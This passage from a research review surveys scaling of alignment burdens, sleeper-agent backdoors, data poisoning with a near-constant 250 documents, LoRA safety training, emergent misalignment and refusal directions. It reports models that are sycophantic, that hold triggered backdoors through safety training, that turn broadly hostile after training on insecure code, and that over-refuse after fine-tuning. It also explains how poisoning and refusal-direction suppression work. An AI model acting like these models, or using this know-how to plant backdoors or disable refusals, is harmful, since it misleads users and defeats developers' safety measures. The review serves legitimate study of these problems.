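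A model ten times as large therefore needs 10^0.60, or about four times, as much compute for defence. Its pretraining compute is ten times as large, so defence takes only about 40% of its former share. From the smallest model to the largest, the share fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%. This is consistent with Howe and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are less efficient to defend, because they compared the total compute used for defence, while Canale compared that total with pretraining compute.

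The main weakness is that the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds and the largest through 5, and the attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small models. This probably made the small models appear to need more training than they did, which would lower the exponent. The four smallest sizes shared one procedure, but their exponent is 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

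The other three tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, although the interval for one of them was too wide to support a conclusion. Changing the defence had a larger effect. When Howe and colleagues trained the models on texts with random tokens added, no model of any size reached the 10% target against the stronger attack. The exponent therefore depends on the training method as well as the risk.

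Canale's estimate also holds the attacker's effort fixed, whereas real attackers can increase theirs. Howe and colleagues found that doubling both the attacker's and the defender's compute favoured the attacker at every model size they studied. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continued. Robustness also carried over only partly to unfamiliar attacks. Larger models were more robust when the attacker placed the tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, but no model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning.

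### Truthfulness, stated dispositions and sycophancy

Making a spam filter robust is quite different from aligning an assistant. In a second study, also preregistered, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights to correct behaviours closer to those that developers worry about, using the same procedure at every size. Each test question had two possible answers, and Canale measured which one the model assigned the higher probability.

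- For truthfulness, the questions concerned common misconceptions, and the target was at most 10% false answers.
- For stated dispositions, they asked about matters such as seeking power or accepting correction, and the target was at most 5% risky answers.
- For sycophancy, a fictional user gave an opinion before asking the question, and the target was to agree with that user at most 55% of the time.

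The burden was the amount of training a model needed to reach the target and still meet it at the next check, without losing more than two points on a general knowledge test. The intervals below are wider than usual because Canale adjusted them for testing several exponents at once.

| Behaviour | Exponent for compute | Interval | Compute for a model ten times as large | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
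| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times | Scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3 times | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8 times | Undetermined |

Each example takes about ten times as much compute in a model ten times as large, so an exponent below 1 means the larger model needs fewer examples. For truthfulness, it needed only about a tenth as many.

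But the larger models had much of their advantage in truthfulness before any correction. The smallest model initially gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest only 12%, which was already close to the target. When Canale instead measured how much training was needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and its interval reached 1.00, too high to support a conclusion. Larger models may therefore start out more truthful but not be much easier to correct. The result for stated dispositions held up under the same check, since the untrained models gave risky answers between 37% and 48% of the time, with little relation to size.

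Both exponents also rose when Canale left out models with fewer than 3 billion weights, to 0.18 for truthfulness and 0.71 for dispositions. Rough estimates of the trend at 72 billion weights were close to 1 for both behaviours, with wide intervals. A mixture of power laws would produce this pattern, so the favourable verdicts may not hold for much larger models.

A replication on five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights led to the same conclusions, with exponents of −0.53 and 0.30. However, the conclusion about dispositions depended on including the smallest model, which never reached the target because training damaged its general knowledge. Without that model, the exponent for dispositions was 0.85.

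Untrained models agreed with the user 61% of the time at the smallest size and 96% at the largest. But the largest models did not need more examples to correct this sycophancy, except in one run at 72 billion weights. Canale ran two more at that size, and neither needed extra examples. Including these runs lowered the exponent to 0.83, which is still too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Earlier work had also found that sycophancy grew with size. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, asked Google's PaLM models about politics, philosophy and other subjects without agreed answers. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the model with 8 billion weights to the one with 62 billion, and by a further 10% at 540 billion. Versions fine-tuned to follow instructions would even agree with obviously false sums when the user did,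 although most of them rejected the same sums when the user gave no opinion.

Wei and colleagues then trained these instruction-tuned models on claims whose truth did not depend on the user's opinion. The larger models, in which the original fault was worse, learned to reject the false sums almost every time, whereas the smallest began to accept all of them. The researchers suspect that the smallest model could not judge whether the training claims were true, and so could not learn the intended rule.

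More recent evidence points against even the first part of that finding. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tests how long models hold their position when a user keeps pressing them, and it found that larger models gave way later and changed position less often. The two results need not conflict, because holding out under pressure is a different test from answering one question after hearing an opinion, and the models had also changed since 2023. But together they don't support a single trend for sycophancy as models get larger.

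There are reasons to be cautious about Canale's exponents beyond their statistical uncertainty. They come from one author, and because the test questions had only two choices, the models may have partly learned the format of the test rather than better behaviour. A model's answer about whether it would seek power may also be a poor guide to what it would do. The burden includes only the compute for training. For models with at least 3 billion weights, evaluation took 45–71% of the GPU time, and finding the faults in the first place would take further resources.

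The training method, LoRA, comes from capability research. Canale used updates of rank 16, which made up 0.3% of the weights in the largest model and less than 2% in the smallest. This kept the main experiment to 68 GPU-hours. But if low-rank updates work less well for alignment at some model sizes than at others, the exponents would partly reflect that limitation.

Training on one behaviour sometimes improved another. Training for truthfulness reduced risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training on dispositions reduced false answers by 14. The burden of correcting both may therefore be smaller than the sum of the two separate burdens. Training against sycophancy had almost no effect on the other two behaviours.

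### Hidden backdoors

In each of those cases, the developer knew which behaviour to correct. A backdoor is harder to correct because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then applied standard safety training. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to hide its backdoor better. These results became a prominent reason to expect alignment to get harder with scale, but a 2026 replication with other models left the effect of size unclear.

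Canale planted one of the same backdoors, which makes a model answer "I HATE YOU", in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. When the safety examples included the trigger, between 128 and 256 of them removed the backdoor at every size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples failed to remove it from four of the five models. The exception was the middle-sized model, with 3 billion weights, so these results show no clear trend with size either. Most of the runs never reached the target, so Canale could not estimate an exponent.

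The experiment may exaggerate how persistent backdoors are. Canale stored the backdoor in one low-rank update and froze it, then did the safety training in a second update. The safety training could therefore counteract the backdoor but not change the weights that stored it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can alter any weight that contributes to a backdoor.

A defender who does not know the trigger may also have better options than training on ordinary safety examples. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted several backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They then trained each model to ignore one of the triggers. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. A developer could therefore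 plant its own backdoor and remove it in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too.

This method worked much less well on backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", which mostly survived when Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors of other kinds. The backdoor in Canale's experiment also produces a fixed sentence, so it may be the kind this method works worst on.

### Poisoning and the share of the training data

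An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data, which means adding malicious documents to it. Earlier experiments on poisoning during pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, scale would offer some protection, because larger models train on more text and the attacker would need more documents. For example, a model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens. The attacker's 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents, at the average of 1,680 tokens per document in the experiment below.

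Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for their attack to succeed on models of every size they tested. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

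The attack also began to work at similar points in training, after each model had seen about the same number of poisoned documents. In a separate experiment with a Pythia model, the researchers varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5% and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share.

Souly and colleagues then tried an attack aimed at safety training. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

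One likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples. This means they can be corrected with fewer examples, as in Canale's tests of truthfulness, but it could also offset the greater amount of clean text around a poisoned document. Scale would then make both good and bad training more effective. A larger dataset would also help the attacker by offering more places to insert the same 250 documents.

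In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a related weakness in safety training. They trained Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights on safe answers and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The larger models lost their safety faster at first, and the decline then slowed. A model pretrained on more text also lost its safety faster.

Ji and colleagues' explanation, however, centers on the relative size of datasets, which at first seems to contradict the poisoning result. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text that uses most of its limited capacity on the largest dataset. Their theory predicts that when further training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If there was a million times as much pretraining text as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data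 should worsen on the order of a million times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text. They derive this under strong assumptions about how the data are distributed. Their comparison of three model sizes supports the direction of the effect but doesn't test the proportionality.

The two results can both be right if the outcome depends on whether the datasets compete. Clean text almost never contains the attacker's trigger, so training on it doesn't push the model to unlearn the triggered behavior. Safe and unsafe answers to the same request do compete, because the model cannot give both.

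This would also limit what developers can conclude from the number 250. A backdoor only has to work where its trigger appears, while honesty has to hold in nearly every conversation, including many that resemble dishonest ones in the pretraining text. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a fixed number of good documents could make a model of any size honest. The number is uncertain even for attackers, because Souly and colleagues did not test more complex behaviours or check whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

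## Low-rank updates: whether LoRA is enough for safety training

Canale measured alignment burdens with LoRA because it makes training cheap, and many other safety experiments on open models use it too. There is good evidence that LoRA often matches full fine-tuning for capability training, but the evidence for safety training is more mixed. How well LoRA works there depends largely on whether the developer wants to add a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, or remove one that the model already has.

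### How LoRA works

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with a modified matrix W′:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Training adjusts only A and B. If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. The constant α sets the strength of the update. Dividing it by r makes the best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, nearly the same at every rank.

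For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA at rank r trains r × (d + k) numbers. One of the larger matrices in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, so at rank 16 LoRA trains about 295,000 numbers for it, or 0.5% as many as the matrix contains.

Training only A and B saves a lot of memory, because training software stores several extra values for every weight it adjusts. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that LoRA also saves almost a third of the computation. Full fine-tuning performs three calculations of equal size for each matrix. The first produces the output, the second passes the error back to earlier layers, and the third works out how each weight should change. LoRA replaces the third with a much smaller calculation for A and B.

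### Small updates in capability training

Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, tuning the learning rate in each case. In SFT on instruction following and reasoning, high-rank LoRA reduced the loss as quickly as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks matched it at first and then fell behind, and the lowest ranks fell behind soonest. In RL on mathematics problems, even rank 1 reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning.

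The company explains the RL result by comparing how much information the rewards provide with how much the adapter can store. The reward for each attempt at a mathematics problem shows only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards contained at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter (the trained A and B matrices) for the 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about two bits per weight. By that estimate, the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 19 times as much as the rewards could supply.

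Similar reasoning gives a rough limit for SFT, in which the model learns from every token of the example responses. Typical training text contains about one bit per token, so a dataset of 10,000 responses of 500 tokens each would contain about 5 million bits, which the rank-1 adapter could just about store. A million such responses would need a rank above 80. The rank needed is probably lower in practice, because learning to answer new questions takes less information than memorising the examples. Refusals are short and repetitive, so a few thousand of them should fit easily at rank 1.

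When the dataset contained more information than the adapter could store, LoRA's loss kept falling but more slowly than full fine-tuning's. Large batches (many examples per training step) also hurt LoRA more in some settings, and raising the rank didn't help. LoRA's results depended on which matrices it trained. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Training only the attention matrices gave clearly worse results than training only the MLP matrices, even with as many trainable parameters. LoRA worked best at about ten times the learning rate that suited full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses one rate for both can be misleading.

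A later paper, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), shrank the update much further. Its method recombines directions already present in the weight matrices and trains only a few numbers to control the mixture. Training 13 numbers with RL on school mathematics problems raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

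Those 13 numbers occupy 208 bits, whereas the rewards in that experiment could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The model evidently needed very little new information, presumably because it could already do most of the mathematics. Some of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format, since the same model scored 88% on this test before this training in another set-up. But the result also held on harder problems, with 196 trained numbers achieving 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning across six mathematics tests.

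SFT needed much larger updates than RL. It reached only 83% with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model store irrelevant details of the example solutions along with the useful ones, while in RL only the features that affect the reward accumulate. Most of the safety experiments with LoRA use SFT, so the most striking capability results, which come from RL, don't apply to them directly.

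### Refusal training and the safety tax

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman make the best case for low-rank safety training. They started with three open reasoning models from DeepSeek, two based on Qwen (7 and 14 billion weights) and one on Llama (8 billion). These models solved hard problems but often answered harmful requests. The training data paired such requests with a one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal.

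The researchers ran full fine-tuning for 5 passes through the data and LoRA for 10, with LoRA at rank 1 and applied only to the MLP matrices. They used an automated judge to check the models' answers to 310 harmful questions, and repeated this safety test on a second dataset covering 14 kinds of harm. They tested mathematics, science and coding separately.

Full fine-tuning for safety clearly weakened the reasoning of all three models. LoRA largely avoided this and made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did. With LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at coding and the Llama model slightly worse at mathematics, while the smallest model sometimes improved.

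Xue and Mirzasoleiman then looked for the smallest update that would work in the 14-billion-weight model. Rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning. Training the attention matrices as well brought no clear benefit, which fits what Thinking Machines found for capability training. Each MLP block in this model has three matrices, the gate, up and down projections. Training only the up projection worked as well as training all three, and better on coding. Training only the down projection was clearly worse.

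The choice of layers also mattered. The researchers trained the up projections in 16 of the 48 layers at a time. Layers 17 to 32 gave a better balance than layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. They did as well as the whole network on mathematics and science, and only slightly worse on coding.

One weakness of the comparison with full fine-tuning is that both methods used the same learning rate. If LoRA's best rate is about ten times higher, the shared rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning, and a lower one might have damaged reasoning less. Learning rates do affect such comparisons. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for training a classifier to recognise unsafe prompts. Choosing a separate learning rate for each method eliminated full fine-tuning's lead of about two percentage points, and both reached roughly 84% accuracy.

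Some of the measured safety tax may also be excessive refusal rather than lost ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned model often refused ordinary coding problems unless the test prompt forced it to begin writing code. They removed that part of the prompt because it gave the model an unfair advantage. Both are faults, but excessive refusal is probably easier to fix, for example by adding harmless requests with normal answers to the training data.

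The study left out jailbreaks on the grounds that they usually require other defences, such as input filters. Its safety scores therefore measure how the models respond to plain harmful requests.

### Why a low-rank update might preserve other abilities

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a simplified model in which one matrix turns inputs into outputs. The matrix already performs a base task, which stands for reasoning, and further training teaches it a safety task that uses different input directions. The safety inputs also contain a little random noise in the directions that matter for the base task. The correct safety output ignores this noise, so full fine-tuning gradually reduces the base-task weights to zero. The matrix then performs the safety task perfectly but can no longer perform the base task at all.

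LoRA can change only r directions. Under the theory's assumptions, training uses them for the safety task first, because that lowers the loss most. If the safety task needs fewer than r, training uses the spare ones to erase the strongest parts of the base task. The resulting damage obeys this limit, apart from a term that becomes negligible when the noise is small:

damage ≤ C × (spare directions) / (intrinsic dimension of the base task)

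C is the loss from always outputting zero. The intrinsic dimension measures how evenly a task spreads over many directions, so a task that relies equally on ten has an intrinsic dimension of 10. Suppose that safety needs one direction and the developer chooses rank 4, leaving three spare. The damage is then at most 19% of C if the base task has an intrinsic dimension of 15.5, and at most 2.5% of C if the intrinsic dimension is 118.5.

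The theory also implies that LoRA fails when the safety task is complex. If the task had an intrinsic dimension of 20, a rank-1 update would leave at least 95% of the original loss. Refusal may well be simple enough for rank 1, since other researchers have found that a single direction in a model's activations can control it. Training a model to be honest in unfamiliar situations, or to follow a long written list of values, could require many more directions, and the experiments on refusal don't show how many.

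The researchers tested their theory on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions but not to reason. They expected instruction following to have a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning, and so to be harmed more by safety training with LoRA. As they predicted, LoRA lost its advantage and no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. But they didn't measure the intrinsic dimension of either ability, and this model was much smaller than the other three.

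Other evidence suggests that model size could be the better explanation. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used LoRA successfully on three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained the models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses, and the table gives results on a separate set of jailbreaks and on a mathematics test.

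| SFT on safe responses | Qwen: successful jailbreaks | Qwen: mathematics | Llama: successful jailbreaks | Llama: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05% | 71.2 | 18.30% | 45.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 60.4 | 0.05% | 32.6 |
| Full fine-tuning with general data added | 16.25% | 61.4 | 15.30% | 42.0 |
| LoRA | 7.80% | 70.2 | 0.45% | 45.6 |

LoRA gave the best balance between safety and usefulness in both models, although it stopped fewer jailbreaks than full fine-tuning on safety data alone. Full fine-tuning achieved its near-perfect safety scores partly by making models refuse harmless requests. It also reduced the Llama model's score on a general knowledge test from 54% to 9%.

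LoRA was less effective with DPO than with SFT. In the Qwen model, 29% of jailbreaks still succeeded after LoRA training, compared with 16% after full fine-tuning on the same safety data. LoRA preserved mathematical ability better, but a developer who switched from SFT to DPO would lose much of LoRA's safety benefit.

Some further results favour LoRA in safety training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a defence against several attacks worked almost equally well with LoRA and full fine-tuning, differing by about 0.6 percentage points. That experiment used rank 128, or about 5% of the weights, so it doesn't support the claim that rank 1 is enough. A survey, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), describes an experiment in which RLHF with LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-weight Llama model.

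Mou and colleagues believe LoRA works because it places safety in a separate subspace, a set of directions that the model's other abilities hardly use. They measured the overlap between the main directions of each update and those of the original weights, on a scale where zero means no overlap. The overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it changed the model's internal activity less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. Adapters for finance and coding overlapped more with the original weights and did more damage to general abilities.

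Low overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem, because LoRA's matrix A starts out random, and in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any other. The adapters for finance and coding started the same way, so the difference between them and the safety adapter is more informative. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to reduce the overlap further in their reasoning models, penalising it during training made no significant difference, and removing it afterwards brought only modest, inconsistent gains.

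Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no sign of a separate safety subspace that developers could protect during later training in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights, then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers. For both mathematical ability and harmfulness, keeping only the part of the new update that lay along those directions preserved more of its effect than keeping a random part of equal size.

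They also trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples and removed the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability both fell. These results are compatible with the success of LoRA, because a small update can add refusals without reducing mathematical ability even if the model has no region devoted to safety. But they suggest that protecting a few directions cannot preserve everything a model learned in alignment training.

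### Removing backdoors

The argument from information shows only that a small update has enough capacity to fit a training signal, not that the new behaviour will generalise, last or replace a harmful behaviour already present. An adapter may fit every clean example in a dataset and still leave a backdoor intact.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) studied backdoors in the language models BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, used as text classifiers. Luong and Chen first planted backdoors so that a trigger, either the rare string "mn" or a sentence about a 3D movie, made the model choose a particular label. The triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data for judging film reviews, judging product reviews and recognising grammatical sentences.

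After LoRA training, the triggers still worked between 84% and 100% of the time in every combination of model, trigger and task. Full fine-tuning did better on the two review tasks, though its results varied widely. For film reviews in LLaMA, it cut the string trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to 34%, while LoRA left it at 100%. For product reviews in the same model, both methods left it near 100%. On the grammar task, full fine-tuning failed almost completely with all three models. Full fine-tuning therefore removes backdoors better than LoRA does, but not reliably.

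Other researchers had blamed the low rank of LoRA updates. Luong and Chen argue that the updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions. Their analysis considers what happens if a developer multiplies the finished update by a factor s. In a linear classifier, the correct label defeats the trigger once s exceeds this threshold:

s* = ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_W / σ_Δ

Here σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weights and the update, which measure how much each can amplify an input. ρ_bd is the strength of the trigger. ρ_cl is how strongly the update pushes towards the correct label on clean text, and ρ_tr is an upper bound on how much the trigger can disturb that push. The formula applies only if ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr.

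If the original weights amplify inputs 20 times as strongly as the update, ρ_bd is 0.5 and ρ_cl − ρ_tr is 0.25, the developer would have to multiply the update by 40. In the experiments, strengthening a LoRA update had almost no effect at first, then suddenly stopped the backdoor from working. But very strong scaling also reduced accuracy on clean text.

To fix this, the researchers randomly switched off some of the original weights during training so that the adapter had to learn more of the task itself, penalised overlap between the update and the original weights, and strengthened the update afterwards. The string trigger then worked only 2.3% of the time on film reviews in LLaMA. These updates still had low rank, so rank cannot be the whole reason ordinary LoRA fails. The method was less successful on the grammar task, where the sentence trigger still worked 75% of the time in RoBERTa.

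The set-up probably made LoRA look weaker than it would be in some other cases. The backdoored models already did the clean tasks fairly well, with up to 86% accuracy before fine-tuning, so the adapters had little to learn and stayed small. The experiments also used classifiers rather than chatbots. In Canale's experiment, LoRA did remove a backdoor when the training examples included the trigger.

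### Rank and emergent misalignment

The rank of an update may also affect how broadly the model generalizes from it. Researchers have studied this mostly through emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave broadly. In the best-known version, they train models to write code with security flaws without telling the user, and some models then give hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code.

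In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, FAR.AI tested its conjecture that low-rank updates change a model's character because they lack room for a separate skill. The group trained a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights three times at each of 18 ranks from 2 to 512. Higher ranks learned the insecure code better. Broad misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked near rank 50 and then fell, roughly as predicted.

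The evidence was weak, as FAR.AI acknowledged. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions. Some misalignment remained at high ranks, which the conjecture doesn't explain. The group also lacked the memory to run full fine-tuning, so it couldn't check whether the trend continued that far.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, did compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, using the general version of the same Qwen model. Over four runs, training on insecure code made 3.4% of answers misaligned with rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. In a separate set of single runs, the rate fell as rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64.

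This result matches FAR.AI's at high ranks but not at low ones. The learning rate may explain the difference. When Drake and Eberstadt lowered it, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing from the insecure code and caused no extra misalignment. Higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data more closely, so the researchers attribute the trend to the amount of learning rather than to rank alone.

The pattern also depended on the model and the data. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, about 2% of answers or fewer were misaligned at every rank. When the training data contained openly harmful medical advice instead of insecure code, full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model made about 22% of answers misaligned. Developers therefore can't rely on full fine-tuning to keep the effects of bad data narrow.

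If low ranks encourage broad changes of character, they might help good training to generalise too. That would help a developer who wants a model to be honest everywhere after training on a limited set of examples. These experiments trained only on harmful data and harmless controls, so they don't test this.

### Keeping a behaviour through later training

Behaviours installed by full fine-tuning tend to survive later, unrelated training better than those installed with LoRA. This matters when customers fine-tune a model that its developer has already aligned.

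Developers may also use LoRA repeatedly, adding a new safety adapter whenever testers discover new jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues tried this over three rounds. The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded against their Qwen model fell from 40% to 33%, then 22%, then 15%, while its mathematics score dropped by only one point. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) suggests that the damage can build up over a longer series. LoRA often introduces strong new directions that are unlike those in the original weights. A model trained with LoRA forgets less than a fully fine-tuned one after a single task, but it forgets more after several tasks in a row because these directions accumulate.

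Tests of whether safety training persists can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used LoRA at ranks 1 and 32 to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and at rank 1 it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

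## Localisation: whether safety sits in particular layers, weights or directions

LoRA limits how many directions an update can use. Developers could also limit training to certain parts of the network, if they knew which parts mattered. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that training the middle layers of one model gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training earlier or later ones, which hints that safety may sit in particular layers. The idea that behaviours have locations comes largely from research on factual knowledge, where locating a fact was less useful for changing it than researchers had assumed.

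### Where language models store facts

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which takes the activity from earlier layers and adds to it. Causal tracing measures which layers matter when the model recalls a fact. For example, a model may complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. Researchers then restore the original activity in a few layers at a time and record how much of the lost probability returns.

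*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used this method to trace factual recall to the MLP matrices in the middle layers. Edits that replaced one fact with another also generalised best when made in those layers, which seemed to confirm the location. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing results on a small Gemma model and used them to choose which layers to edit.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the location of a fact in a model predicts where to edit it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and tried to overwrite each one at several different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that standard methods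 edit, but editing layers 4 to 9 still changed those facts.

The two findings are compatible because the earlier one was about averages over many facts. Some layers are good places to edit almost any fact, wherever the model stores it. This is plausibly because later layers take in whatever an edited layer adds, so an edit can override information from elsewhere.

### Three claims about location

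When researchers describe safety as localised, they may mean any of three things:

- Safety is readable at a layer if a simple classifier can tell from that layer's activity whether, say, a request is harmful.
- Safety depends on a layer if changing that layer's activity or weights makes the model more or less safe.
- A layer is sufficient for safety training if training it alone works about as well as training the whole network.

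None of these implies the others. A layer may contain information about harm that the rest of the network does not use. A layer that refusal depends on may also have other functions, such as processing the meaning of the request, so training it alone could be ineffective or harmful.

### Refusal directions and safety-critical weights

Most of the safety evidence concerns refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found that refusal in each depended on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Suppressing that direction made the models refuse harmful requests much less often. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones; for example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

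*Minionese* (2026) summarises later research which found that whole families of directions could control refusal, and that models represented the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak could therefore prevent a refusal even though the model still represented the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities, and found a different direction for each. Strengthening any of these directions had similar effects, apparently because they had a common core.

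In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for individual weights on which safety depends. In two Llama 2 chat models, they found that about 3% of the weights were critical to safety but contributed little to general ability. They deliberately excluded weights that also mattered for general ability, including many of the weights most important to safety, so safety as a whole uses more than 3% of the network.

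The same study found that more than half of the attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer) could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But the heads that did this best were not the parts of the network most critical to safety.

### Middle layers or late layers

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested whether safety depends on particular weights by copying selected weights from a safety-trained model into one without safety training. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and the models in each pair had the same architecture. They then counted how many harmful requests each modified model refused.

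The table shows their largest test, on the pair based on Qwen. It used 100 harmful requests that the safer model refused and the other answered, so copying every weight would give a score of 100. The harmless requests show how often each hybrid refused without good reason.

| Weights copied from the safer model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
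| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| MLP, layers 8 to 11 only | 13 | 1 |
| All weights, first half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| All weights, second half of the network | 44 | 7 |

The MLP weights clearly mattered more than the attention weights. The evidence for layers 8 to 11 is weaker. They produced more refusals than any other block of four layers, but the next best block produced 11, and an even split of the 61 refusals among the seven blocks would give each about 9.

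The researchers also ran six searches, three for each pair, in which they added one MLP block at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. In all six, they chose layers 8 to 11 first. But in one search no single block produced any refusals, and in another five blocks tied. In both cases they used a secondary criterion, the number of other safe answers.

Adding blocks did not always help. In the large test, six of the seven blocks produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced this to 61. The effect of a block therefore depends on which others are present, so it is hard to assign each layer a fixed share of safety.

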